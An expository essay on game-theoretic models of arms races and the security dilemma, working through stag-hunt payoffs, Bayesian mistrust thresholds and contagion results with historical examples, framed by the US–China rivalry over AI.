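# Signalling and misperception in great-power arms races, from the Cold War models to the rivalry over AI

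## Arms races as games, and what each side does not know

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up their weapons, partly in response to one another. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Such races are expensive and often leave the states in them no safer than before. Scholars of international relations have long asked why states enter them anyway. The question has returned with the rivalry between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which some people think must become an arms race too.

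Some arms races happen because one state wants something that it can get only by being stronger. A race between two states that would both rather not have one is harder to explain. Each state arms because it cannot rule out that the other means it harm, and each takes the other's weapons as a reason to build more of its own. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to check whether this explanation is consistent and how much fear it requires, which is hard to judge in words alone.

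### One table, two games

Suppose that two states, A and B, each choose whether to arm or hold back without first seeing the other's choice. Game theorists give each state a number, called a payoff, for each of the four possible outcomes to show how much the state likes that outcome. Here mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side and mutual arming is worth 0. If only one state arms, it gets 1.5 and its rival gets −2. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

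| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | −2, 1.5 |
| A arms | 1.5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by holding back and 1.5 by arming. If B arms, A gets −2 by holding back and 0 by arming. So A does better by arming in either case, and so does B. In this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both states arm and get 0, when both could have had 1. Better information would not change the outcome, because a state certain that its rival would hold back would still arm.

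In another version of the game, only the payoff for arming while the other side does not changes, from 1.5 to 0.5. It might be lower because weapons are expensive and a state gains little from bullying a neighbour that leaves it alone.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | −2, 0.5 |
| A arms | 0.5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B arms, A should still arm, since 0 is better than −2. But if B holds back, A now does best by holding back too. Each state does best by matching the other. This game is usually called the stag hunt, after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Some writers call the game an assurance game or trust dilemma.

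An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither state would gain by changing only its own. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both states arm. The stag hunt has that equilibrium and a second, in which both hold back. Both states in the stag hunt prefer mutual restraint, but a state that expects its rival to arm has to arm as well. If each expects the other to arm, both will, and both expectations will prove correct. The outcome therefore depends on whether each trusts the other to hold back.

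The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, write the reward for arming alone as g and the loss from holding back alone as l. The table is a stag hunt whenever g is below 1 and l is above 0. In the example g is 0.5 and l is 2. (There is also an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random, which they set aside.)

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) distinguished the games by motive. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state has an offensive reason to arm, which is to exploit a rival that holds back, and a defensive one, which is to avoid being exploited by a rival that does not. In a stag hunt, it has only the defensive reason. Jervis added that a prisoner's dilemma repeated without a known end comes to resemble a stag hunt, since each state would give up the chance to exploit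 the other if the other did the same.

Which game a state thinks it is in can depend on which outcomes it considers. Jervis reproduces a memorandum of March 1903 in which W. G. Nicholson advised Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence on a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson weighed three outcomes. If only Britain built a railway, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage; if only Russia built one, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage; and if both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be spent. He concluded that the balance of advantage lay with building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. The two tables above differ only in how mutual restraint compares with arming alone, so a state that leaves out mutual restraint cannot tell a prisoner's dilemma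 from a stag hunt.

Scholars have not always distinguished between the games either. A review of the political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2006) describes the prisoner's dilemma as the usual assumption in work on cooperation between states. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare apply it to the Cold War, and say the superpowers armed because neither could be sure the other was not arming. That reason fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which a state would arm even if it were sure the other was not.

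### Types and beliefs

So far each state in the game has known the whole table, including its rival's payoffs, but real governments do not have this knowledge. In 1903 the British government could observe Russia's railways but not how much Russia would have valued a mutual decision not to build them.

Game theorists model such doubt as a game of incomplete information, in which each player has a type that it knows and its rival does not. The simplest version has two types. A peaceful type, or security seeker, has the stag-hunt payoffs, so it likes mutual restraint best but arms if it expects the rival to arm. An aggressive type arms whatever the rival does, as a state with the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs would. A state's mistrust, q, is the probability it assigns to its rival being aggressive.

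A peaceful state with q equal to 0.1 should hold back if it believes that a peaceful rival would do the same. Holding back gives it a payoff of 1 nine times in ten and −2 one time in ten, an average of 0.7. Arming gives it 0.5 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.45. If the rival is in the same position, then "hold back if peaceful, arm if aggressive" is a Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that each type of each state does as well as it can, given its beliefs about the rival's type and about what each type of rival will do. In another Bayesian equilibrium, peaceful states arm too, because each faces a rival that is certain to arm, and 0 is better than −2. If q is high enough, only this armed equilibrium remains.

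Two types are too few, since governments have mixed aims and change them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also assume that the level of mistrust is common knowledge, meaning that each side knows how far the other distrusts it, knows that the other knows this, and so on. This assumption will often be false, but it makes the game easy to solve and gives a clear starting point for asking what happens without it.

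Mistrust changes when a state learns something, and Bayes' rule says by how much. Suppose that an aggressive rival always enlarges its arsenal, and that a peaceful one does so with a chance of one in four, out of fear. Imagine 1,000 possible rivals, with q at 0.1. A hundred of them are aggressive and all of these build. Of the 900 peaceful ones, 225 build. So a state that sees its rival building knows it is facing one of 325 builders, of whom 100 are aggressive, and its mistrust should go up to 100/325, or about 0.31. In one line:

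new q = 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25) ≈ 0.31

The belief changes because the types differ in how likely they are to build. If peaceful states always built too, q would stay at 0.1 after a build-up, and if they never built, it would rise to 1. The rise to 0.31 is enough to make a peaceful observer arm. Even if it expects a peaceful rival to hold back from now on, holding back is now worth about 0.08 to it and arming about 0.35. Its rival would then have to interpret that build-up in turn. A spiral is a run of mutual arming in which each step answers fear raised by the last.

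### From Herz to Kydd

John Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, before the mathematical models of it existed. He argued that where groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each must worry about attack and so gathers power. This makes the others less secure and drives them to prepare for the worst, and since nobody ever feels entirely safe, they all keep gathering power. The historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea at about the same time. According to *\`To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats could overcome the suspicion between them.

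Neither showed that sensible people would get caught in this way. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether they would in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot. It seems that a small initial fear might grow through any number of such steps.

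Schelling later included the paper in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. The 1980 edition (Schelling, 1980) gives payoffs much like those above: 1 for no attack, 0 for a joint attack, 0.5 for attacking alone and −0.5 for being the only victim. Each side has a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, accident or a hidden taste for war, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is 0.2 on each side, restraint is worth 0.64 and striking 0.4, so neither side adds a deliberate attack to the existing risk. If the chance is 0.8 for one side only, the other does better to strike first. The more dangerous side can foresee this, so it strikes too. Either the initial fears are bad enough to make both sides attack for certain, or they have no further effect and "he thinks I think" reasoning adds nothing to the risk.

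Schelling did produce gradual escalation with a different model, in which each man's nervousness makes the other more nervous and a nervous man is more likely to fire. He conceded that such a theory was physiological rather than intellectual. His negative result depends heavily on the assumption that both sides know the basic chances of attack, which removes most of the uncertainty a real householder and burglar would face.

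Jervis did more than anyone to turn these ideas into a theory of how states behave. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), still the standard reference, attributes much of the spiral to psychology, meaning systematic errors in how leaders judge other people's motives. In the 1978 article, he defined the security dilemma as the fact that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. He also described two connected failures of empathy that make the dilemma worse. Leaders fail to see that their own arms may frighten others, so they also miss that others may be arming out of fear.

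His example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. Senator Tom Connally suggested that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, agreed, and said that a nation which felt threatened should remember the proverb about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need worry about. On this reasoning, a Soviet objection could only mean that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. In the calculation above, Acheson had set the chance that a peaceful state would react badly at zero, when it should have been closer to one in four. If that chance is zero, any bad reaction raises q to 1.

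A wiser official might have avoided that mistake, but even with the right figure in the formula, mistrust still triples. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, used a formal model of an arms race to make the general point that a build-up can make a rival more afraid even when neither side is biased. So a spiral is not by itself evidence of poor judgment. Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and distinguishes several kinds with different causes and cures. He writes that in spirals that stem from the security dilemma, states take their threatening measures "deliberately and wittingly".

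Scholars still disagree about how strongly the security dilemma constrains states. Jervis thought its strength varied and depended most on the fear of being exploited (the size of l, in the notation used here). After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, but Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not. Sebastian Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, great powers will hardly ever reach the peaceful equilibrium of the stag hunt.

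### Reassure or stand firm

When a rival starts to build up its forces, a government has to decide how to respond. Jervis's 1976 book compares two competing sets of advice on that decision.

In the spiral model, the rival is probably a frightened state seeking security. Threats and new weapons will confirm its fears and it will respond in kind, so the government should offer reassurance, address legitimate complaints and show restraint where it safely can. In the deterrence model, the rival is probably an aggressor looking for weakness. It will accept any concession and ask for more, so the government should arm and make clear that it will fight. A teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the two models as similar in kind and opposite in substance. In both, a state adopts a policy that leads to war because it wrongly expects the policy to make the other side comply. The failed policy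 is threatening a state that only wanted to be safe in the spiral model, and appeasement in the deterrence model.

Jervis gave a historical case for each danger. France in the early 1920s kept a large army and moved quickly against any German assertiveness, and he thought this might have created needless hostility. In the 1930s the British tended to think Hitler wanted only limited and legitimate changes, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with the existing order, but Jervis wrote that it "helped destroy Europe". A state that is alert to the security dilemma is therefore more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour.

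The stag-hunt table gives rough payoffs for the two errors. A peaceful state that arms against a rival that would have held back gets 0.5 instead of 1, and may also set off a spiral. A peaceful state that holds back against an aggressor gets −2 instead of 0. With these payoffs, misplaced trust is the worse mistake, which helps explain why firmness so often looks prudent. But how much weight to give each mistake depends on how likely each type of rival is, and the two schools disagree about those odds.

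The table leaves out part of the case for deterrence. An aggressive type in this game arms whatever the other side does, so standing firm protects a state without discouraging anyone. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study discouragement in a separate game, in which one side is tempted to start a conflict and the other threatens to retaliate.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Most of this literature uses "misperception" broadly. Jack Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) applies it to wrong estimates of the capabilities and intentions of adversaries and third states. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use narrower categories. They define mistrust as uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, misperception as imperfect observation of its actions, and misunderstanding as uncertainty about what the adversary has observed in the past or how far it now trusts you. They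 note that Jervis, despite his book's title, wrote mostly about what they call mistrust.

American and Chinese officials disagree about who is changing the status quo over Taiwan. The United States acknowledges China's claim to the island but tacitly guarantees the island's security. At the 2022 Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that his country's policy had not changed but that China's apparently had. The Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, told the same conference that supporters of Taiwanese independence and outside forces were the ones changing the status quo.

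Part of this is mistrust. Beijing cannot be sure whether Washington would be content with present arrangements or would like to see Taiwan independent, and Washington cannot be sure whether Beijing would tolerate those arrangements indefinitely or means to end them by force. Each side could observe everything the other did without error and still be unsure of its aims.

Misperception is a mistake about what a state did. In the models, e is the probability that one side sees the other arming when it has in fact held back. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans regarded the trip as consistent with the status quo, Acemoglu and Wolitzky write, while China saw a significant escalation. The model assumes that there is a fact about which action the first state took, but the two governments disagree about whether the visit was a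 provocation. China misperceived an act of restraint if the American reading was correct, but made no error if its own reading was. A Speaker also does not take orders from the president, so even a provocative visit would have been weak evidence of what the White House wanted.

Misunderstanding arises afterwards, when one side interprets the other's response. If American officials had assumed that Beijing saw Pelosi's visit as they did, a hostile Chinese response would have looked unprovoked. By Bayes' rule they should then have become more suspicious of China, although China was only responding to what it thought it had seen. Something similar could happen in the other direction. Wei also said at the conference that China would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded. The American side took this as an escalation, while the Chinese side maintains that it restated a familiar position. Beijing's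 loud protests over Pelosi's visit should have reduced Washington's doubt about how China saw it. They may not have removed that doubt, since governments sometimes protest at things that do not alarm them.

Misperception, mistrust and misunderstanding also differ in their remedies. Satellites and inspectors can reduce misperception, and Jervis thought that inspection could relieve immediate worries and give warning of future dangers. He also pointed out that even a perfect inspection system could not rule out a state developing aggressive aims later, so mistrust can survive a complete view of the rival's arsenal. To resolve a misunderstanding, a state has to find out what its rival believes it saw, and the rival needs some reason to tell the truth.

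## How two states that both want peace can end up arming

Governments can rarely be sure of a rival's aims, so it matters how much doubt two peaceful states can tolerate before they arm. In the running example, where g is 0.5 and l is 2, a peaceful state did better by holding back when its mistrust was 0.1 and by arming when its mistrust was 0.31. The level of mistrust at which arming becomes the better choice lies somewhere between those two values.

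### The threshold of mistrust

Suppose that a peaceful state expects a peaceful rival to hold back and an aggressive one to arm. If it holds back, it gets 1 with probability 1 − q and −l with probability q. If it arms, it gets g with probability 1 − q and 0 otherwise. Holding back is at least as good as arming when

(1 − q) − ql ≥ (1 − q)g

which rearranges to

q ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)

On the right-hand side, 1 − g is what a state loses by arming needlessly, and l is what it loses by misplaced trust. The larger l is relative to 1 − g, the less mistrust it takes to make the state arm.

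In the running example the threshold is 0.5/2.5, or 0.20, and at that level both actions are worth 0.4. At 0.25, holding back is worth 0.25 and arming is worth 0.375. A state can therefore want peace, be 75 per cent confident that its rival does too, and still do best by arming.

Peace also requires both states to be at or below the threshold. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that a reputation for being peaceful does not help a state that distrusts its rival. Suppose B is certain that A is peaceful, but A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B is aggressive. For A, holding back is worth at most 0.1 and arming is worth 0.35, so A arms. B knows how much A distrusts it and can predict that A will arm, so B's best reply is to arm too, even though it is certain that A is peaceful.

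This argument only works if B knows how much A mistrusts it, and governments can be badly wrong about that. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) quotes a 1999 commentary on India and Pakistan. According to the commentary, people in India often said that Pakistan understood India had no hostile designs on it, while in Pakistan there was a strong sense that a major Indian attack could threaten the nation's survival. An Indian government that accepted the first view would not have foreseen a Pakistani build-up driven by the second.

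Low mistrust makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. The armed equilibrium, in which each state expects even a peaceful rival to arm, exists at every level of mistrust, including zero. Below the threshold, a peaceful equilibrium also exists, and the model does not determine which of the two will occur.

### Offence, defence and the price of a mistake

Acemoglu and Wolitzky call g the first-strike advantage and l the second-strike disadvantage, and connect both to the offence-defence balance. According to Jervis, the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. A shift towards offence should raise g, because a state gains more by arming alone, and raise l, because a state that has not armed is easier to overrun.

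In the running example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 while keeping l at 2 lowers the threshold from 0.20 to about 0.09. Lowering l from 2 to 0.5 while keeping g at 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.50, so a state that well protected can hold back even when it sees a 50% chance that its rival is an aggressor.

The fear of being exploited can keep the threshold low even when a state has little to gain by exploiting others. If arming alone were worth no more than mutual arming, so that g was 0, the threshold with l at 2 would still be only 0.33. Jervis illustrates a dispute about l with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters replied that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still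 disagreed about what to do.

Jervis separates two questions about the balance between offence and defence. The first, which matters most for arms races, is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose 50 cents is enough. If one side adds $100 million of weapons, the other restores its position with $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and the increases soon become negligible. If it takes $1.20 to offset a dollar, each response is larger than the one before. The second question is whether, with existing forces, it is better to attack or to wait. This matters most in a crisis, when a state may strike because it fears that its rival is about to.

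Governments act on what they believe about the balance between offence and defence. Before 1914, European leaders expected the next war to be like Bismarck's, which he had won quickly and with fairly small losses. Jervis argues that this belief made them spend heavily on arms, respond sharply to each other's increases and seek allies in advance. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Navies had judged the balance correctly. Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications made attacking a fleet in port hopeless, so each navy prepared to defend itself when war broke out.

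The offence-defence balance is also hard to define. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, list several definitions from earlier work, including the ease of conquest and the relative cost of attacking and defending forces. Their own definition covers technology, doctrine, geography and anything else, apart from the quantity of arms, that helps an attacker or a defender. German tanks in 1940 were more useful for attack because they fought in independent divisions instead of moving at the pace of the infantry, so counting tanks would not have shown the balance. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe add that leaders have often overestimated the strength of the offence, as Austria-Hungary did when it invaded Serbia in 1914 and Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980.

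Bressler and colleagues dispute the common view that more offensive advantage is always worse for states. In their model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is very strong, because a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. They do worst at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where deterrence is expensive and wars are long. They do better again when offence is very strong, because war is likely but short, and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against. Bressler and colleagues urge caution about this last result, since the improvement comes from one state conquering the other. Their findings are compatible with the threshold, which concerns when peaceful states will hold back and not how well off they will be if they fail to.

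The threshold also depends on the value of peace, because g and l measure gains and losses relative to the difference between mutual restraint and mutual arming. If that difference doubled and nothing else changed, g would fall to 0.25 and l to 1, and the threshold would rise to about 0.43. Trade can make peace more valuable, but Jervis doubted that it was often sufficient. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the two countries fought each other in the Second World War.

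### When peaceful states are not all alike

In the model so far, every peaceful state has the same threshold. If 5 per cent of states are aggressive and the threshold is 0.20, no peaceful state has reason to arm unless it expects other peaceful states to arm. Kydd's 1997 model similarly has greedy states that want war and security seekers that want peace. Baliga and Sjöström note that if its greedy states are rare enough, their existence gives security seekers no reason to arm.

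Now suppose that peaceful states differ. As before, 5 per cent of states are aggressive. Another 20 per cent are peaceful but very exposed, with an l of 12, which gives them a threshold of 0.04. The remaining 75 per cent are ordinary peaceful states with a threshold of 0.20. The exposed states arm because a 5 per cent chance of meeting an aggressor is above their threshold. The ordinary states would have tolerated that risk, but now a quarter of all states are arming, which is above their threshold too, so they also arm.

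Economists call this kind of spread contagion, and it happens here because the exposed states pass the fear on. In a two-type model there are no states in between, so rare aggressors frighten nobody. With three types, the fear still stops spreading if aggressors make up less than 4 per cent of states. Baliga and Sjöström asked what happens with a continuous range of types, where there is always a state slightly more fearful than the next.

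### Contagion with private costs

In the model, each state has its own cost of arming, c, which its rival does not know. This cost may be money, or political and moral discomfort. A state gains a if it arms alone and loses d if only its rival arms. Each state's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −d |
| State arms | a − c | −c |

Mutual restraint is now worth 0, where before it was worth 1, but the game is otherwise familiar. A state whose cost is below a is aggressive and arms whatever its rival does. A state whose cost lies between a and d has stag-hunt payoffs. After rescaling to the standard payoffs, its g is a/c and its l is (d − c)/c. Each state therefore has its own threshold. It arms if the chance of facing an armed rival is above

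(c − a) / (d − a)

Costs range from 0 to some maximum below d, so any state would arm if it knew its rival was arming. F(c) is the probability that a state's cost is below c. Both sides know F, and one state's cost carries no information about the other's.

If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with d = 1.5 and a = 0.05, then the 5 per cent of states with costs below 0.05 are aggressive and arm. Every state therefore faces at least a 5 per cent chance of an armed rival. That risk leads any state with a cost below 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.45, or about 0.12, to arm as well. At least 12 per cent of states will then arm, which raises the cut-off again.

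| Round | Least chance of an armed rival | States that now arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | cost below 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | cost below 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.12 | cost below 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.23 | cost below 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.38 | cost below 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.60 | cost below 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.92 | all |

The most peaceful state, with a cost of 1, would hold back if its rival's chance of arming were no more than about 66 per cent. By the last round that chance is at least 92 per cent, so this state arms too. The rounds are steps of reasoning that all take place before anyone builds a weapon. Every state ends up arming and bearing the cost. The 95 per cent that are not aggressive would have liked mutual restraint best, and even the aggressive 5 per cent prefer it to mutual arming.

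Baliga and Sjöström show that contagion takes in every type when

F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c

They call this the multiplier condition. Suppose a state with cost c believes that all states with lower costs will arm. If it holds back, it expects to lose F(c)d. If it arms, its cost is c, less whatever it might gain from arming alone. So if the condition holds, a state always prefers to arm once it expects every more warlike state to do so. In the example, F(c) equals c, so the expected loss from holding back is 1.5c, which is never less than c.

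Their first theorem has two parts. If the multiplier condition holds, then for any a above zero there is only one equilibrium, and every type arms in it. If the condition fails, then for small enough a there is also an equilibrium in which some types hold back. The proof of the first part is short. If some types did hold back, there would be a cut-off type that was indifferent between the two actions. Its cost would have to equal its expected loss from holding back plus its expected gain from arming alone. Since that gain is above zero, its cost would be greater than F(c)d, which the multiplier condition does not allow. (If the two states had different cut-offs, the same argument would apply to the lower one.)

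The only equilibrium left is the one in which both states arm. With two types, when aggressors were rare, there was also a peaceful equilibrium, and one could hope that sensible leaders would settle on it.

The same thing happens even if aggressors are very rare. Suppose a is 0.001, so that only one state in a thousand is aggressive. The cut-off rises much more slowly at first, to about 0.002 and then 0.005, but each increase is about one and a half times the last. It reaches 0.87 in the fifteenth round and covers every state in the sixteenth. All the states can hold back only if a is exactly zero.

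This result requires each government to follow the reasoning for sixteen rounds and to be sure that its rival will too. Few cabinets would probably do so when the original danger was one in a thousand. Seven rounds from a danger of one in twenty is more plausible, but still demanding.

### Where contagion stops

The result also depends on how costs are distributed. Suppose F(c) = c³, so that most states find arming expensive and few find it cheap. With a again at 0.05, the cut-off rises from 0.05 to 0.0502 and stops, because too few states fall below it to frighten those just above it into arming. The multiplier condition now fails for every cost between 0 and about 0.82.

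Contagion stops in this case because few states are nearly aggressive, not because aggressors are rarer, at about one in 8,000. If a is 0.1, one state in a thousand is aggressive, the same share as in the sixteen-round example where everyone arms, yet the cut-off stops at about 0.101 and almost nobody arms except the aggressors. Everyone arming is also an equilibrium in the c³ case, so peace is possible but not certain. Once the condition fails, the number of aggressors matters again. If a were 0.4, about 6 per cent of states would be aggressive, and contagion would spread to everyone even with this distribution.

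Whether fear spreads depends on how common nearly aggressive states are, and no government has a good way to count them. The model assumes that both sides know F, the distribution of arming costs, and agree on it. It also requires those costs to be spread out. Suppose 99 per cent of states have costs between 0.45 and 0.55. A state with a cost of 0.4 then has at most a 1 per cent chance of meeting a more warlike state, and contagion dies out. Baliga and Sjöström accept that their condition requires a lot of uncertainty about the size of a rival's payoffs. Two governments can agree that the other is almost certainly peaceful and still end up arming, if neither knows how strongly the other dislikes arming. If each has learned this fairly precisely through long acquaintance, they should be safer than the theorem suggests.

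Contagion also requires doubt on both sides. If everyone knows B's cost, A's peaceful types don't have to guess at B's motives, so they can hold back if B is going to. B then has to worry only about the truly aggressive types of A. In the first numerical example, B can tolerate that risk as long as its own cost is above about 0.12. So being known to be peaceful helps a state here if it can tolerate the chance that its rival is an aggressor. The state in the two-type model armed despite its reputation because its mistrust, at 0.3, was higher than it could tolerate.

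A further assumption is that every state would arm if it knew its rival was arming. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, relax this by letting some costs exceed d. If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, with the original values of a and d, a quarter of states never arm. The cut-off then stops at about 0.18. In the only equilibrium, about 9 per cent of states arm, compared with the 2.5 per cent that are aggressive. If the maximum cost is 1.6, only about 6 per cent of states never arm, but that is enough to limit the share that arms to a third. A few committed doves can therefore greatly reduce arming, because other states can count on their restraint. There may be no such doves among great powers that see each other as serious threats.

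The assumption that one state's cost of arming carries no information about the other's is defensible. Baliga and Sjöström mention the prestige of being a nuclear power, the need to please a domestic constituency and a leader's other spending priorities, all of which vary from country to country. But some unknowns are common to both states, such as the offence-defence balance. If a new weapon favours the attacker, both sides have more reason to arm.

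In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) model this case. The balance determines whether both states are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and each state gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of it. A state with a low enough reading is sure that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and arms. A state with the lowest reading at which any state might hold back expects a rival with a lower reading to arm. In the paper's main examples, it also thinks its rival's reading is as likely to be lower as higher, so it faces at least an even chance of an armed rival. If its threshold is below one half, as it is in the running example, it arms too. The same argument then applies to each higher reading in turn, so both states arm whatever their readings.

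Two states can therefore both be certain that they are in a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain, and still arm, because at some later step in this chain of beliefs they are no longer certain. Acharya and Ramsay treat such long chains as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them, rather than taking them literally. They think the model fits the period before the First World War, when the important unknown was military technology, better than the period before the Second, when the important unknown was what Germany wanted. If holding back is safe enough to put the threshold above one half, the argument fails and the states may cooperate.

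So the peaceful equilibrium still disappears without the assumption of independent costs, although the states then arm for a different reason. Baliga and Sjöström cite Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, who found that there can be a single equilibrium either when types are independent and uncertain enough or when they are closely enough related.

In the models so far, each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. This fits two governments approving secret programmes in the same year, but it fits most arms competition poorly. Jervis notes that a state which can survive being exploited can wait and see what its rival does. Two states can also break a large bargain into small steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. When states move in turn and see each other's moves fairly reliably, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that low mistrust can rule out the armed outcome altogether.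 Baliga and Sjöström show that an exchange of messages can make an arms race unlikely if aggressive states are rare enough. A state that chooses only once also has nothing to learn from, whereas real arsenals usually take years to build, and rivals watch them grow.

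## What an arms build-up tells a rival

The first example of Bayes' rule assumed that one in four peaceful rivals would build up arms out of fear. Under that assumption, a rival's build-up raised a state's mistrust from 0.1 to 0.31. The size of the increase depends heavily on the assumption, which governments have no good way to check.

Suppose that a peaceful state's mistrust, q, is 0.1, that an aggressive rival always builds, and that a share b of peaceful rivals would build in the same circumstances. After the state sees a build-up, Bayes' rule gives

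new q = q / (q + (1 − q)b)

| Peaceful states that build | Mistrust after a build-up | Mistrust after restraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0 |
| All | 0.10 | (never happens) |

Game theorists call an equilibrium separating when the types act differently, as in the first row, and pooling when they act alike, as in the last. In the middle case, out of every 100 states, 10 aggressive and 27 peaceful ones build, so mistrust rises to 10/37, or 0.27. This exceeds the threshold of 0.20, so the observer should arm, even though the builder is still nearly three times as likely to be peaceful as aggressive. Mistrust would stay below the threshold only if more than about 44% of peaceful states built.

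The same battleships can therefore mean different things, depending on whether a peaceful state in the builder's place would have built them too. In 1907 Kaiser Wilhelm II told a reporter from the *Daily Telegraph* that Germany was building its navy against the Japanese. If the British had believed him, they could have concluded that even a Germany with no designs on Britain would have built the ships. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd calls the claim preposterous and says it only worsened relations between the two countries.

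Watching a rival cannot make a rational state more fearful on average, so a build-up can raise its mistrust only if restraint would have lowered it. With b at 30% and mistrust starting at 0.1, the state has a 37% chance of seeing a build-up, which raises its mistrust to about 0.27, and a 63% chance of seeing restraint, which lowers it to zero. The average, weighted by those chances, is still 0.1.

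### Kydd's model of the spiral

So far b has been an assumption. In Kydd's model, it arises because bad intelligence leads some peaceful states to build up arms.

1. Chance makes each state either aggressive ("greedy", in Kydd's terms) or a security seeker. Each learns its own type but not its rival's.
2. Each state receives a private intelligence estimate of its rival's type, which is right more often than wrong. A state with an alarming estimate is fearful, and one with a reassuring estimate is trusting. The rival does not see the estimate.
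3. In the first round, each state decides whether to build weapons. It can also attack at once.
4. Each state sees what the other did and revises its beliefs.
5. In the second round, each state decides whether to attack. Nobody builds in this round, because the game ends before new weapons could be used.

Each state is therefore unsure both what its rival wants and how its rival sees it. The model needs both kinds of doubt, because if all security seekers had the same information, they would normally all act alike and b would be either 0 or 1. The model also needs an advantage to striking first, because without one there would be no danger of war between two security seekers.

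In the equilibrium Kydd uses to represent the spiral, every type of state builds except trusting security seekers. A build-up therefore shows that the rival is either aggressive or afraid.

Suppose that q, a state's mistrust of its rival, starts at 0.1 and that estimates are wrong 30% of the time. An alarming estimate raises q to about 0.21, and a reassuring one lowers it to about 0.05. A security seeker knows that its own aims are peaceful, so it puts the chance that a peaceful rival has had a false alarm about it (b in the earlier table) at 30%. Two peaceful states can then be in one of three situations.

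| Estimates | Chance | First round | Mistrust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reassuring | 49% | Neither builds | 0 on both sides |
| One alarming | 42% | Only the fearful state builds | Builder 0, other state 0.14 |
| Both alarming | 9% | Both build | 0.46 on both sides |

Suppose the standard payoffs apply in the second round, with attacking in place of arming. If only one state built, the other's suspicion has risen but is still below the threshold of 0.20. Its restraint has also shown the builder that it is peaceful, so both can now hold back. If both built, each state's suspicion started just above the threshold and is now far above it, so both attack. Each responded to a false alarm with a sensible precaution, which the other reasonably took as further evidence of aggression.

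These figures rest on assumed first-round behaviour. Whether each type would choose to act this way depends on what weapons cost and how much a state gains or loses when only one side builds.

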